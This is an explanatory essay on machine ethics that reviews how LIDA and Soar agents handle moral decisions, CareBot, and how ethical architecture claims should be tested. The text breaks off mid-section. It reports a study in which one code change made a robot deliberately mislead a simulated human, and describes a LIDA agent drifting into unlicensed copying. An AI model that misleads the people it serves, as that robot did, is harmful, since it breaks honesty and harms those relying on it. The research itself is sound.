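# How to judge proposals for artificial agents whose ethics are built into the whole system

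## What does it mean to say that an agent's ethics are built in?

Researchers in machine ethics try to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. Computer ethics, by contrast, concerns what people do with their computers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) introduced machine ethics to engineers. They set aside whether a machine can be a genuine moral agent, with a mind and free will, and saw the engineering problem as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents.

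To say that an agent's ethics are built in is to claim that it behaves ethically because of its architecture, and not only because of the rules or values that someone has loaded into it. Some researchers work on a single decision procedure or safeguard, while others make whole-system proposals, which are designs for a complete agent. They expect ethical behaviour to follow at least partly from how the whole agent works. Such proposals exist for LIDA, a model of the mind based on a psychological theory of consciousness; Soar, a general architecture that dates from the early 1980s; active inference, a theory of agents that choose actions expected to bring preferred observations and reduce uncertainty; and OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at general artificial intelligence.

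Suppose a care robot brings an elderly man his evening heart tablet and he refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, ask for his reason, remind him in half an hour or call a nurse. Missing the dose may harm him, but he has a right to decide about his own treatment. That right may carry less weight if he is confused or has mistaken the tablet for another one.

### Architecture and moral content

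A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a mind's memory, perception, decision and learning, meant to serve many tasks. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes it as the task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge. An architecture does nothing without content. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) gives the formula "BEHAVIOR = ARCHITECTURE x CONTENT" and compares an architecture to a word processor, which offers a fixed set of methods for composing many documents.

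The multiplication sign is figurative, but the idea also applies to ethics. In the care robot, the memory, speech recogniser and planner are part of the architecture. The moral content includes the rule that a competent adult may refuse treatment and the number used to rank a missed heart tablet as worse than a missed vitamin. When the robot handles the refusal well, both the architecture and the moral content have contributed, but an observer can't tell from the robot's behaviour how much each contributed.

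The main alternative to a whole-system proposal is an ethical module that engineers add to an existing controller. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used a module they call an Ethical Layer. It generates a few possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and scores the outcomes against a set of ethical rules. It can then block an action or make the robot's ordinary controller carry one out. In the care robot, such a layer might predict that a reminder every two minutes would distress the man, and block the reminders. The rest of the robot would stay the same, including the part that selects which facts about him the robot uses. A whole-system proposal would let moral considerations affect those earlier steps too.

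Whether the agent reasons about ethics is a separate question. The usual terms for discussing it come from the philosopher James Moor, who proposed them in 2006 and restated them in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Moor calls any machine whose actions help or harm people an ethical impact agent, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine's limit on daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, and works out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and he thought that to stop at implicit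 ones was "to be content with too little".

A tablet dispenser that locks after one dose and alerts a nurse after two missed ones is an implicit ethical agent. A robot that represents the harm of a missed dose and the patient's right to refuse, and weighs them before acting, is an explicit one. Both may call the nurse on the same evening, so an observer cannot tell from one choice which kind of machine made it. The phrase "built in" can be confusing because Moor credits implicit agents with "a kind of built-in virtue". In whole-system proposals, it means that the agent behaves well because of its architecture, which could be true or false of either kind of agent.

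Proposals also differ in where the moral content comes from. In a top-down approach, designers translate an ethical theory or a set of rules into a program. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, points out that this assumes people already know enough about ethics to write it down. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, which assumes that somebody can supply enough correctly labelled ones. Hybrid approaches combine the two. In one that *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes, the system learns how good or bad various outcomes are, then applies an ethical theory to those values to reach a decision.

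For the care robot, a top-down designer might write the rule about competent refusal directly. A bottom-up designer might collect thousands of refusals with nurses' judgements of the right response. Delphi, a language model for everyday moral judgement, is an example of this approach. Its training drew on 1.7 million human annotations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). A hybrid designer might fix the duties to avoid harm and to respect the man's decisions, then let the robot learn from agreed cases how serious the harm must be before it calls someone.

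The routes fail in different ways. A rule-based robot goes wrong if the rule is bad or if the robot misjudges whether the man is competent. A trained robot goes wrong if nobody who labelled the examples had met a case like his. *Specifying Agent Ethics* notes that explicit rules are generally easier to verify, because engineers have long checked symbolic programs, whereas guarantees about learned behaviour are probabilistic and rest on strong assumptions. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) accordingly held that different strategies need different criteria of success. But the choice of route does not determine the architecture. All Soar agents share one architecture, and a programmer could write the refusal rule by hand or have the agent learn from reward.

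### Four claims that need different evidence

Proposals for ethical architectures often fail to distinguish four claims. The representation claim is that the architecture can represent moral considerations. The performance claim is that an agent using the architecture makes acceptable choices in some domain. The attribution claim is that those choices come from the architecture and not from the moral content. The persistence claim is that the agent keeps making acceptable choices in new situations and as it becomes more capable. None of these claims follows from the one before it. For example, the care robot may accurately represent the man's right to refuse and still nag him.

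A single worked example is enough to establish representation, since the claim is only that the architecture has the capacity. The designer shows where the robot stores the refusal and the risk of a missed dose, and then shows a run in which changing either one changes the calculation. This standard is easy to meet, because any general-purpose programming language can represent a duty too.

Judging performance requires a sample of cases from the domain, a standard of acceptability fixed beforehand, and a count of successes and failures. Moor favoured this empirical approach and expected a robot to do well in some situations and badly in others. He thought a robot's justifications would be better evidence than its agreement with human verdicts, because humans disagree about ethics. That advice is harder to apply now that language models produce fluent justifications. *Anthropomorphism in the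 age of Large Language Models* (2026), summarising work by Haas and colleagues, describes the resulting "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

The choice of test cases also matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, reviewed tests of moral competence in language models and found that they relied too heavily on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. If a tester describes the care robot's evening as a conflict between a patient's autonomy and his health, the tester has already identified much of what matters morally. In the flat, the robot has to work this out from seeing a man turn his head away and hearing him mutter something.

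A few good answers can also mislead. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) showed this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* by placing nine frontier language models in three simulated jobs, including that of an environmental monitor that detects a chemical leak while under orders to wait for legal review. They wrote every dilemma in five wordings that kept the morally relevant features and the numbers constant, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times. At a single level of stakes, changing only the wording could shift how often a model took the action being tested by as much as 99 percentage points. These were one-decision simulations of language models, so the result has no direct bearing on LIDA or Soar. But it counts against informal evaluation, which supports a system with example scenarios whose results look reasonable. If the care robot calls the nurse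 when the man says "I don't want it" but leaves him alone when he says "I'd rather not have it", a demonstration using only one of those sentences would look fine and miss the inconsistency.

To establish attribution, an experimenter has to vary the architecture and the content separately. In a content swap, the experimenter keeps the architecture and changes the moral content. In an ablation, the experimenter removes one component to see whether the effect disappears. A baseline is a simpler or rival system that gets the same task and the same information. If a plain script with the same rule about refusals handles the heart tablet case equally well, the result can't be credited to the architecture.

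Vanderelst and Winfield carried out what amounts to a content swap. They used two small humanoid robots in an arena with two response buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One robot stood in for a human who did not know which button was right. The other had the Ethical Layer and did know. About once a second, the layer considered five actions: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It predicted where both robots would end up and gave each a score,

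q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the final distance from the incorrect button. The score is low near the wrong button and approaches one further away. A last step combined the two scores into the value that the layer tried to maximise. With that value set to the human's score, the robot pointed out the correct button whenever the "human" headed for the wrong one. With the value set to the robot's own score, it went to the rewarded button itself and ignored the human. With the human's score made negative, it pointed a "human" who was heading for the right button towards the wrong one.

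Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code between these conditions. The prediction machinery stayed the same, so it cannot explain why one robot was helpful. The experiment was small and artificial, and the prediction module assumed that the human would obey the pointing arm. It also tested ethics added as a separate layer, and an architecture with ethics built in throughout might in principle resist such a change. A designer who believes an architecture would resist it can test this with the same kind of swap. In the care robot, the designer could replace concern for the patient with, say, concern for the clinic's record of doses taken, and see whether anything in the design stops the robot from pestering him.

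Persistence is the hardest of the four to support. The evidence has to come from situations that the designers did not use in building or tuning the agent, and from repeated tests as its abilities grow. Libert and colleagues found that a current language model's success on one scenario did not predict its competence on another. New abilities also give an agent options that earlier tests did not cover. A care robot that can only speak and fetch may respond very well when a man refuses his tablet. Once it can cook and plan a day ahead, it could also crush the tablet into his yoghurt. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that even if engineers created a genuine moral agent, nothing would guarantee that its values matched human ones, especially if it were autonomous. This is a philosophical argument without an experiment behind it, but it distinguishes moral competence from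 having the values that people hoped for.

### The case for building ethics in

The best argument for whole-system designs starts from the limits of what designers can predict. Allen, Wallach and Smit noted that engineers may treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program. This would produce a "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation fits what its designers predicted. They doubted that designers could predict enough, because hundreds of engineers may work on one machine, perhaps without any one of them fully understanding how its parts will interact.

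In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz wrote that the world is open, so new entities and events will appear that no designer anticipated. For example, a cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, the machine starts up, and the cat sprains an ankle leaping off. Scheutz observed that robots of this kind have built-in precautions for some contexts, but that these precautions fail in situations nobody anticipated.

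Scheutz then went through the obvious repairs, which also apply to the refused tablet. Suppose engineers add a list of forbidden actions, with forcing the man to swallow at the top. The robot now does nothing, which may also be wrong if his heart is failing. The engineers add "do nothing" to the list and tell the robot to take the best action that remains. Sometimes no action will remain, because calling the nurse breaks a promise of privacy and another reminder amounts to harassment. They then let the robot choose the forbidden action with the highest utility, but its utilities may reflect battery life and punctuality and leave out how serious a wrong is. If they add moral values to the utilities, the robot needs a number for the harm of a missed dose in time to act, and nobody knows that number.

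Scheutz's own example reverses the case. A bedridden patient in severe pain asks the robot for medication, but the robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, and the connection is down. Scheutz thought a human carer would resolve this by reasoning with explicit obligations and norms (rules or expectations about how an agent should behave), probably with some help from empathy. He thought the carer would also be ready to justify any broken rule afterwards. He concluded that robots need moral capacities "deeply integrated" into their control architectures.

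Another reason for integration is that moral considerations may matter long before an action is up for approval. Scheutz's list of open problems begins with detecting that a situation is morally charged at all. A filter on proposed actions cannot help if the robot never noticed the man's slurred speech, or if its planner never suggested asking him about it. Laird describes Soar as having separate bodies of knowledge for proposing actions, evaluating them and applying the chosen one, and a moral consideration could enter at any of these. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) draw on duty-based ethics to argue for a related view, that ethics is an internal rather than an external constraint on an autonomous agent.

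This is a good case against thin safeguards, but a weaker one for any particular architecture. Some of the problems that defeat the patched robot, such as missing information and too little time, would also trouble an integrated one, and Scheutz left open how to choose among several impermissible actions. An added module can also do more than veto actions. The Ethical Layer generates its own alternatives and can impose one, so a better layer might well include asking the man why among them. An explicit agent still reasons with concepts that somebody gave it or that it learned from somebody's examples, so its moral content is also limited by what people foresaw. Whole-system designs may still do better than patched ones, but testing this requires comparing them with the same moral content on both sides.

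*The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (Scheutz, 2017) restated the argument for a wider readership. Scheutz observed that morality runs through every level of society, from etiquette to law, and argued that robots in human settings will have to meet people's normative expectations or risk causing harm. He called for moral competence in every cognitive system intended for human social contexts, and reported that very few researchers in the cognitive systems community were working on it. He wrote that no cognitive architecture then had "even rudimentary moral or ethical competence", by which he meant the ability to judge situations by norms and values and to make sound decisions. LIDA's developers had already described how their architecture could support moral decisions, but Scheutz's standard also required a system to make such decisions well. His assessment describes the field as of December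 2017 and is not evidence about later designs.

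## What did the LIDA model of moral decision making show?

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) is a model of the human mind that Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis also used to build software agents. It grew out of IDA, a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) gives the fullest account of how LIDA could handle a moral decision. Its central thesis is that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same machinery it uses to choose a drink or plan a route to the airport, without a special moral faculty.

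Wallach and colleagues wanted LIDA to take in as much ethically relevant information as it can before it has to act, rather than to be a consistent utilitarian or a strict follower of duties. In their view, earlier work had concentrated on single ingredients of moral judgement, such as reasoning or intuition, and had neglected how they work together. Their paper explains a design through examples and contains no experiment.

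### How LIDA chooses an action

LIDA follows global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Baars pictured the nervous system as many specialised processes working in parallel. Groups of these processes compete for attention, and the winning group's contents go out to all the others. Baars identified those contents with what a person is conscious of at that moment. LIDA copies this process of competition and broadcast, but *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, by Franklin, Madl and colleagues, does not claim that a LIDA agent has experiences.

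A LIDA agent repeats a cognitive cycle of sensing, attending and acting. Wallach and colleagues estimate that a cycle takes roughly 300 milliseconds in humans. Because cycles overlap, a person would complete five to ten every second.

Suppose the care robot with the heart tablet is a LIDA agent, and the man turns his head away. Feature detectors pick up the movement, and perceptual memory recognises it as a refusal. The refusal enters a workspace, where it calls up related memories, such as his refusal yesterday. Small programs called codelets then assemble all this into a model of the current situation. The model usually contains too much to deal with at once, so attention codelets search it, each for one kind of content. A codelet that finds its content joins it with related material in a coalition. The coalitions compete, and the system broadcasts the contents of the strongest one to all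 its parts.

The broadcast mainly serves procedural memory, which holds templates for action. Each template links a context and an action to an expected result and includes a numerical estimate of how likely the action is to produce it. Templates that match the broadcast become candidates, and a selection mechanism picks one. The robot then carries out the chosen action, such as putting the glass of water down, and the next cycle begins.

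Feelings supply all the motivation in LIDA. Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory that is always positive or always negative, and its activation measures its current strength. A coalition that includes a strong feeling is more likely to win the competition for attention. Once broadcast, a feeling also strengthens any template that has the same feeling in its context. An agent's values therefore lie in the links between its feelings and particular people, objects and actions.

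Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that these links can be bad. For example, an agent may come to associate negative feelings with anyone outside its own group, and so become prejudiced. They also left open whether a number that represents a feeling can do everything in a decision that a bodily feeling does.

### Deliberating about copied software

In the LIDA model, most moral choices take a single cycle and involve no deliberation. An agent deliberates when a situation seems new and its habits do not fit. This part of the design borrows from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described a deliberate choice as a contest between ideas. For example, a thirsty person thinks of orange juice, then objects that it is too sweet. The person considers a beer instead, but decides that it is too early for beer and then that juice is more nutritious. No further objection comes to mind, so the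 person drinks the juice.

In LIDA, attention codelets act as proposers, objectors and supporters, and another codelet runs a timer. A proposal that reaches consciousness starts the timer. An objection stops and resets it, and a supporting thought or a rival proposal starts it again. If the timer runs out, the proposal goes forward with so much activation that only a crisis is likely to prevent the action.

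Wallach and colleagues applied this to an employee whose company has licensed Adobe Photoshop, an expensive program. After getting used to it at work, the employee feels an urge to copy it onto a home computer.

1. A proposer wins the competition for attention, and the idea of copying the program comes to mind. This triggers a template for deliberation, which creates the timekeeper, starts the timer and writes the proposal into the workspace.
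2. The agent already associates copying with stealing, so the proposal retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" from semantic memory, the store of general knowledge. The rule consists of the same kind of nodes and links as the rest of the agent's knowledge.
3. An objector forms a coalition around the thought that copying the program would be stealing. When this coalition wins, the timer stops.
4. A supporter brings up the point that the employee would use the program for work, which benefits the company that paid for it. The timer starts again.
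5. An objector replies that the employee would also use it for personal projects, and a supporter answers that most of the use would be for work.

Wallach and colleagues ended the dialogue there with "Etc., etc., etc." and did not say whether the employee copies the program. In LIDA, the rule against stealing only delays the action by stopping the timer, and the next supporting thought can restart the timer. A filter on actions, such as the Ethical Layer that Vanderelst and Winfield built, can block an action outright.

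Repetition can make the rule automatic. Each time the agent consciously applies it to a similar case, perceptual memory can learn from the event. Eventually the agent may form a new node that represents "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", with links to negative feelings. From then on, a tempting situation activates this node during perception, which keeps proposers from suggesting the copy.

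The agent can learn permissions in the same way. Some licences let one user install a program both at the office and at home. An agent that often meets this case can learn to copy the software in a single cycle, if it has chosen to do so by deliberation at least once.

This creates a risk that the software example does not explore. If the supporters win the first argument for a bad reason, the agent may turn a bad decision into a habit. A LIDA agent guards against this by creating an expectation codelet with each chosen action. The codelet draws attention to any difference between the expected and actual results, and the agent then becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. But Franklin and colleagues define a desirable result as one whose associated feelings are positive overall. If the copied program works well and nobody finds out, the agent will count the copying as a success unless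 it already feels bad about stealing. Wallach and colleagues accordingly described this learning as moral development only for an agent that has already included moral considerations in its choice and expectations.

### How a poor proposal can win

Such a deliberation could go on forever, and Wallach and colleagues described three ways to prevent that. A codelet loses some activation each time its content reaches consciousness, so the same point becomes less likely to come up again. The timer also gets slightly shorter each time it restarts. The third way, which they had not implemented, is a metacognitive process, which monitors the agent's own thinking and could end the deliberation when it had gone on long enough by picking an option.

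The paper gives no values for the decay or the timer, but made-up numbers can show how the two interact. Suppose the timer starts at ten cycles and loses two at each restart. The objection about stealing takes three cycles to reach consciousness in the first round, and one more in each later round because its activation is falling. It arrives in time in the first three rounds, after three cycles out of ten, four out of eight and five out of six. In the fourth round the timer runs for four cycles and the objection needs six, so the employee copies the program, even though the terms of the licence haven't changed and nobody has answered the objection.

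Proposals and supporters lose activation too, so a weak temptation may give way to other concerns. Wallach and colleagues expected strong rules to outlast weak proposals and force the agent to come up with better ones. For instance, the employee might think of asking the company for a second licence. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) added in a follow-up paper, *Consciousness and Ethics*, that a constraint such as the one against killing can be hard to override because its links to shame or fear give it high activation. In all these cases the result depends on relative strength, which comes from the agent's feelings and its past, so a good argument wins only if it also has strong activation.

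Deadlines make the problem worse. In the 2010 design, a codelet that registers a deadline gains activation as the deadline approaches and keeps shortening the timer. Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that such pressures can lead the agent to choose a response "even when the response is inadequate or incomplete".

Any agent that acts in real time has to stop deliberating at some point. A care robot, for example, should not still be weighing its options while a patient collapses. However, the timer in this design does not depend on how serious the possible wrong is. Seriousness can affect the outcome only if the agent has strong feelings about it.

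### A "morally neutral" model

Wallach and colleagues concluded that "the LIDA model in and of itself is morally neutral". They warned that a LIDA agent may well act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering what others need. In 2011 they explained that the model is neutral because they had not designed such agents around fixed moral rules, values or principles. Like a young adult, a LIDA agent would need a great deal of experience and teaching to become considerate.

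If the same machinery handles decisions about orange juice and theft, then whatever makes the agent treat theft differently must be in its moral content, including the feelings it has learned. This is a significant concession for the idea of built-in ethics. If a designer replaced the rule against stealing with a rule against paying for anything one can copy, the proposers, objectors and timer would work as before, but objections would now come up whenever the agent thought of buying a licence. Nothing in the published design would prevent the change.

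LIDA offers a way to detect that a situation is morally charged, which is the first of Scheutz's open problems. One attention codelet might look for pain in a face and another for distress in a voice. Designers could keep adding codelets instead of having to list every relevant consideration in advance. This is LIDA's best advantage over a filter that checks actions at the end.

But these codelets did not exist. Wallach and colleagues wrote that somebody would still have to design attention codelets sensitive to moral information, and that they did not know whether the job would differ from designing ordinary ones. Several other parts of the moral agent were missing as well:

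- Metacognition. Besides ending long deliberations, this would let an agent ask whether one of its moral rules is a good rule. Wallach and colleagues thought that a fully deliberative architecture had to come first.
- Theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and intend. An earlier paper from Franklin's group had suggested how existing modules might support it, but LIDA had none in 2010.
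- Attentional learning, through which an agent would learn what deserves its attention. The group had planned this but not yet designed it.
- Language. The designers had postponed it until the rest of the model was running.

Wallach and colleagues also questioned whether LIDA could cope with complex scenarios, whether proposers and objectors are too simple to capture how moral rules conflict in a human mind, and whether anyone can understand morality without a full account of its social side. Their abstract promised to "demonstrate how moral decisions can be made", but they closed by saying that their description was "certainly not a demonstration" that fully functioning moral agents will emerge from computers. They presented it as a framework for experiments. The paper comes close to supporting the representation claim because it shows where an agent could store a duty and how the duty could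 affect a choice, but it reports no run in which a stored duty affects a choice.

### The simulated care robot

Five years later, Tamas Madl and Franklin described CareBot, a partly working example, in a chapter of *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (Trappl, 2015). They considered a full ethical theory too hard to implement with the methods of the time, so they proposed keeping the problem small by restricting what the robot can do, and adding rules one at a time as needed. The restrictions can apply at four levels, and CareBot used two of them.

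| Level | What the designers proposed | What CareBot had |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Limits on force, speed and reach | A speed limit, and permission to carry only light objects |
| Immediate reactions | A restricted set of actions, and negative feelings that inhibit harmful ones | Perceptual and procedural memories designed for its few tasks |
| Deliberation | Stored moral rules, and simulation of what each option would lead to | Nothing yet |
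| Metacognition | Checks on the rules themselves, for example with Kant's categorical imperative | Nothing, because the LIDA software did not support it |

CareBot moves around a simple two-dimensional simulation with patients, a kitchen, a power outlet, food, drinks and medication. It has to keep the patients healthy, fetch things for them, recharge its battery and avoid obstacles. It doesn't face the difficulties of real sight and hearing, and its designers gave it the knowledge it needed about the patients and places in advance.

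In the chapter's main example, CareBot is bringing food to one patient when another calls out. One coalition contains the nearby patient and the goal of delivering the food, and another the call and its source. Madl and Franklin wrote that the first coalition would "presumably" win and CareBot would hand over the food. If the call were a medical emergency, an emergency detector would give it a much higher activation and CareBot would attend to the caller. The moral priority in this example comes from the detector and the activation it passes on, and a designer has to supply both.

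CareBot could make this kind of single-cycle choice. Madl and Franklin then imagined a harder case, in which a diabetic patient asks for a sugary dessert. As with the refused heart tablet, the patient's wishes conflict with his health. CareBot would need more hand-coded knowledge to handle this. A detector for sugary food would activate a "concern" node, which would trigger a new behaviour, calling a human carer. If no carer answered, the robot would have to weigh the patient's autonomy against the danger to him. That requires the deliberation described in 2010, which Madl and Franklin said LIDA did not yet have. LIDA's workspace for imagining the results of actions was not ready for such a comparison either.

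They also considered a utilitarian version, in which the robot would simulate how each option makes people feel and compare the totals. To keep the computation manageable, the robot would need limits on how long it simulates and how many people it includes. Beyond those limits it would rely on its learned or programmed feelings, so it would stop calculating in the cases that affect the most people.

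Madl and Franklin's most practical idea is a test procedure adapted from software engineering. Before programmers add a function, they write "moral tests" for it. Each test simulates a situation and defines which outcomes are acceptable. If a patient falls, for instance, CareBot should call for help at once, check for vital signs and injuries, and call an ambulance if necessary. After every change to the robot, the programmers run all the tests again. If they teach CareBot to recharge when its battery is low, and it heads for the power outlet while a patient lies on the floor, the old test fails. The programmers then know they have to restrict the new behaviour.

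Madl and Franklin suggested legal cases and UNESCO's casebooks on bioethics as sources of tests. They also proposed running the tests while the robot is in use, with a mechanism that switches it off if it fails one. Switching the robot off is not always safe, though, because a patient may be waiting for medicine.

The chapter reports no test results. It does not say how many moral tests the designers wrote or whether CareBot passed any of them. Even if CareBot had done well, there was no baseline to show that LIDA was the reason. The designers described LIDA as still far from an adequate basis for human-like ethics.

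### What followed

In the tutorial, written after the CareBot chapter, Franklin and colleagues listed which parts of LIDA existed as working software. The global workspace, procedural memory and action selection were complete. Neither emotions nor deliberate decision making had been implemented in the general software or in any agent built with it. The 2010 moral design relies on both, because feelings provide its motivation and the argument about Photoshop is a case of deliberate decision making. Franklin and colleagues listed moral decision making as partly implemented in an agent, and cited only the 2010 paper and the CareBot chapter.

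Madl and Franklin noted that IDA, an earlier Navy program that assigned jobs to sailors, had used a version of the deliberation mechanism. IDA negotiated with sailors by email and weighed their preferences against the Navy's needs and policies, and the Navy tested and accepted it. This supports the view that the mechanism can work in a real task, but assigning jobs under a fixed policy is very different from deciding whether a policy is fair.

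Franklin's group did compare LIDA with human data on tasks unrelated to ethics. In one experiment, a coloured cue flashed on one side of a screen before a target appeared on the same side or the opposite one. The LIDA agent took 360 milliseconds on average to respond when the sides matched and 380 when they did not, similar to the human participants' times. Another agent reproduced the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets when it follows shortly after the first with a distractor in between. These studies show that the group could derive measurable predictions from LIDA, but nobody appears to have done the same for its account of moral deliberation, which is therefore untested.

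No later implementation of moral decision making in LIDA is known. The research plans in the tutorial include an agent for medical diagnosis and a simulated robot that learns about its surroundings, but no further work on moral decisions. In *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, Hajdas (2025) searched five databases for work on morality or ethics in cognitive architectures, with LIDA among the search terms. CareBot was the only LIDA system among the nine studies that met the criteria, and Hajdas found no evaluation of it beyond the existence of the simulation. The review could have missed relevant work, because it was a bachelor's thesis done by one person in ten weeks and excluded systems with neural networks and papers not in English.

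## What did the ethical extensions of Soar show?

Two groups have put moral rules into Soar agents and published what the agents then did. LIDA's developers never did this for moral deliberation. A robotics group at Dong-A University in Busan, South Korea, built agents for service robots in 2017 and 2018. Researchers at the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which Laird co-directs, have worked since the early 2020s on agents that must comply with laws, orders and norms that may conflict.

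### How Soar chooses an action

A Soar agent's working memory holds its current view of the world, its goals and the results of its reasoning so far. The agent's skills are if-then rules. A rule fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory, and all matching rules fire in parallel. The agent therefore chooses between operators rather than rules. Operators are possible steps, such as saying a sentence, turning left or recalling a fact.

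Laird describes the choice as a cycle with five phases. For the care robot and the refused heart tablet, it might go like this:

1. Input. Perception adds to working memory that the man has turned his head away.
2. Elaboration. One rule interprets the movement as a refusal. Others propose operators: accept the refusal, ask for a reason, remind him later, call a nurse. Evaluation rules then create preferences, which can reject an operator, rank it above or below another, or estimate its future reward as a number.
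3. Selection. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to pick one operator.
4. Application. Rules for the selected operator, say asking for a reason, create a command to speak.
5. Output. The command goes to the loudspeaker, and the cycle starts again.

Sometimes the preferences don't determine which action to choose. For example, one rule may rank asking above calling the nurse while another ranks them the other way round. Soar then registers an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace in which the agent can plan, search its memory or ask somebody for help. Soar runs the same five phases in the substate as everywhere else.

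A designer who wants to build ethics into Soar can start from this mechanism, because the architecture itself detects the conflict. *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2023) describes a prototype that uses it, representing rules and norms as goals that produce preferences between plans. In one example, a driver faces a medical emergency. The speed limit favours one speed and the duty to preserve life favours another, so the preferences conflict and an impasse follows. To resolve it, the agent generally needs more knowledge, such as that a life matters more than a speed limit. Somebody has to supply that ranking, or the agent has to learn it. The agent also needs a rule that recognises that the speed limit applies, because without one there is no conflicting preference and no impasse.

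### A robot that refuses to walk

The Busan group's first experiment was much simpler. In *Implementation of a Refusable Human-Robot Interaction Task with Humanoid Robot*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017) connected Soar to ROS, a common software framework for robots, and ran them on a small humanoid. The robot recognised six spoken commands: "stand", "down", "yes", "no", "go" and "stop". It nodded at "yes" and shook its head at "no". It also recognised simple marks through its camera. An O meant a safe situation, and an X meant a dangerous one or, in the abstract's words, an "abnormal or immoral situation".

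At first the robot carried out all six commands. After it saw the X, it refused "go" and said it could not do it, but it still obeyed the other commands. When the researchers showed it the O, it walked again. They reported that it also responded correctly when they mixed the commands and marks in arbitrary order, but they didn't say how many trials they ran.

Four rules handled the camera images:

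- If the camera sees an X or a triangle, disable walking.
- If it sees no object, carry on as before.
- If it sees a circle, walk forward.
- If the last shape was an X or a triangle and someone says "go", keep walking disabled and speak the refusal.

None of these rules describes a danger. Dang and colleagues had in mind a robot that might fall off a table or walk into another robot, but the rules don't mention table edges or other robots. A person has to look at the scene, judge that walking would do harm, and hold up the X. People therefore did the moral classification before the robot decided anything. The researchers did part of it when they gave the X its meaning, and whoever held up the X did the rest by judging that it applied.

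If someone showed the robot an X in the middle of an empty floor, it would not walk, even though walking would be safe. If someone showed it an O at the edge of a table, the third rule would send it over the edge. If a programmer swapped the two shapes in the rules, the robot would not walk when it was safe to do so. Soar would run those rules just as well, because the word "immoral" is only a label and doesn't affect what the program does.

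The experiment shows that Soar can run on a physical robot and make it decline a command, which could be a useful safety feature. In Moor's terms, the robot is an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine with a withdrawal limit. Dang and colleagues chose Soar over DIARC, a robot architecture that other researchers had already used for rejecting commands, because Soar has general memories and learning mechanisms that they thought essential for ethical reasoning. But the four camera rules use neither Soar's store of facts nor its record of past events. The paper leaves developing an artificial moral agent to future work.

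### Food orders and Asimov's laws

The group's other paper from that year gave the agent more factors to consider. The four-page *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2017) presented an agent for home service robots. It is the only Soar system in the review by Hajdas, who summarises it as follows. Simulated family members ask for food, and the agent receives data about their health. It can obey, refuse, or partly obey by suggesting a different food. It gives each option a utility score and picks the highest-scoring one.

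Hajdas found no formal validation. A run counted as a success if the agent ranked its options and chose the one with the highest score, which tests whether a program can find the largest number in a list. Suppose a diabetic woman asks for cake, and the designers' formula gives 2 points to serving the cake, 4 to refusing and 6 to offering fruit. The agent offers fruit. If a mistake in the formula gave the cake 9 points, the agent would serve it, and by this criterion the run would be just as successful. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

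A year later the group replaced the utilitarian theory with ranked rules. Van Dang, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot*, started from the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The group modified the laws to give the robot a fixed order for selecting a food or recommending a healthier alternative. It also added rules for emergencies, with priority values that depend on the family's circumstances and how urgent the situation is.

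According to the abstract, experiments confirmed that the agent's decisions were "logically and ethically valid" and complied with both the original and the modified laws. Compliance is evidence that the program works as specified, but it is evidence of ethical validity only if the laws and priority values are right. The abstract mentions no outside standard for checking them, such as the judgement of nurses or of the people who would eat the food. The hardest moral question in such a home is probably how far an ill person may decide what to eat, and giving health a fixed priority settles it before the robot is switched on.

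### The warehouse patrol

*Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, by Jones and Wray (2024), is the most informative experimental study of ethics in Soar because it gives the same agent the same norm in two different forms. The agent is a simulated robot that patrols a maritime warehouse on a grid. It has to visit a set fraction of the cells along the walls and return to its starting point within a set number of moves. Crates block its way, and a cell with a barrel takes twice as long to cross as an open one. The only norm, a matter of courtesy, is that the robot should avoid entering a cell that a person occupies.

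The robot plans its route with A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total cost,

f = g + h,

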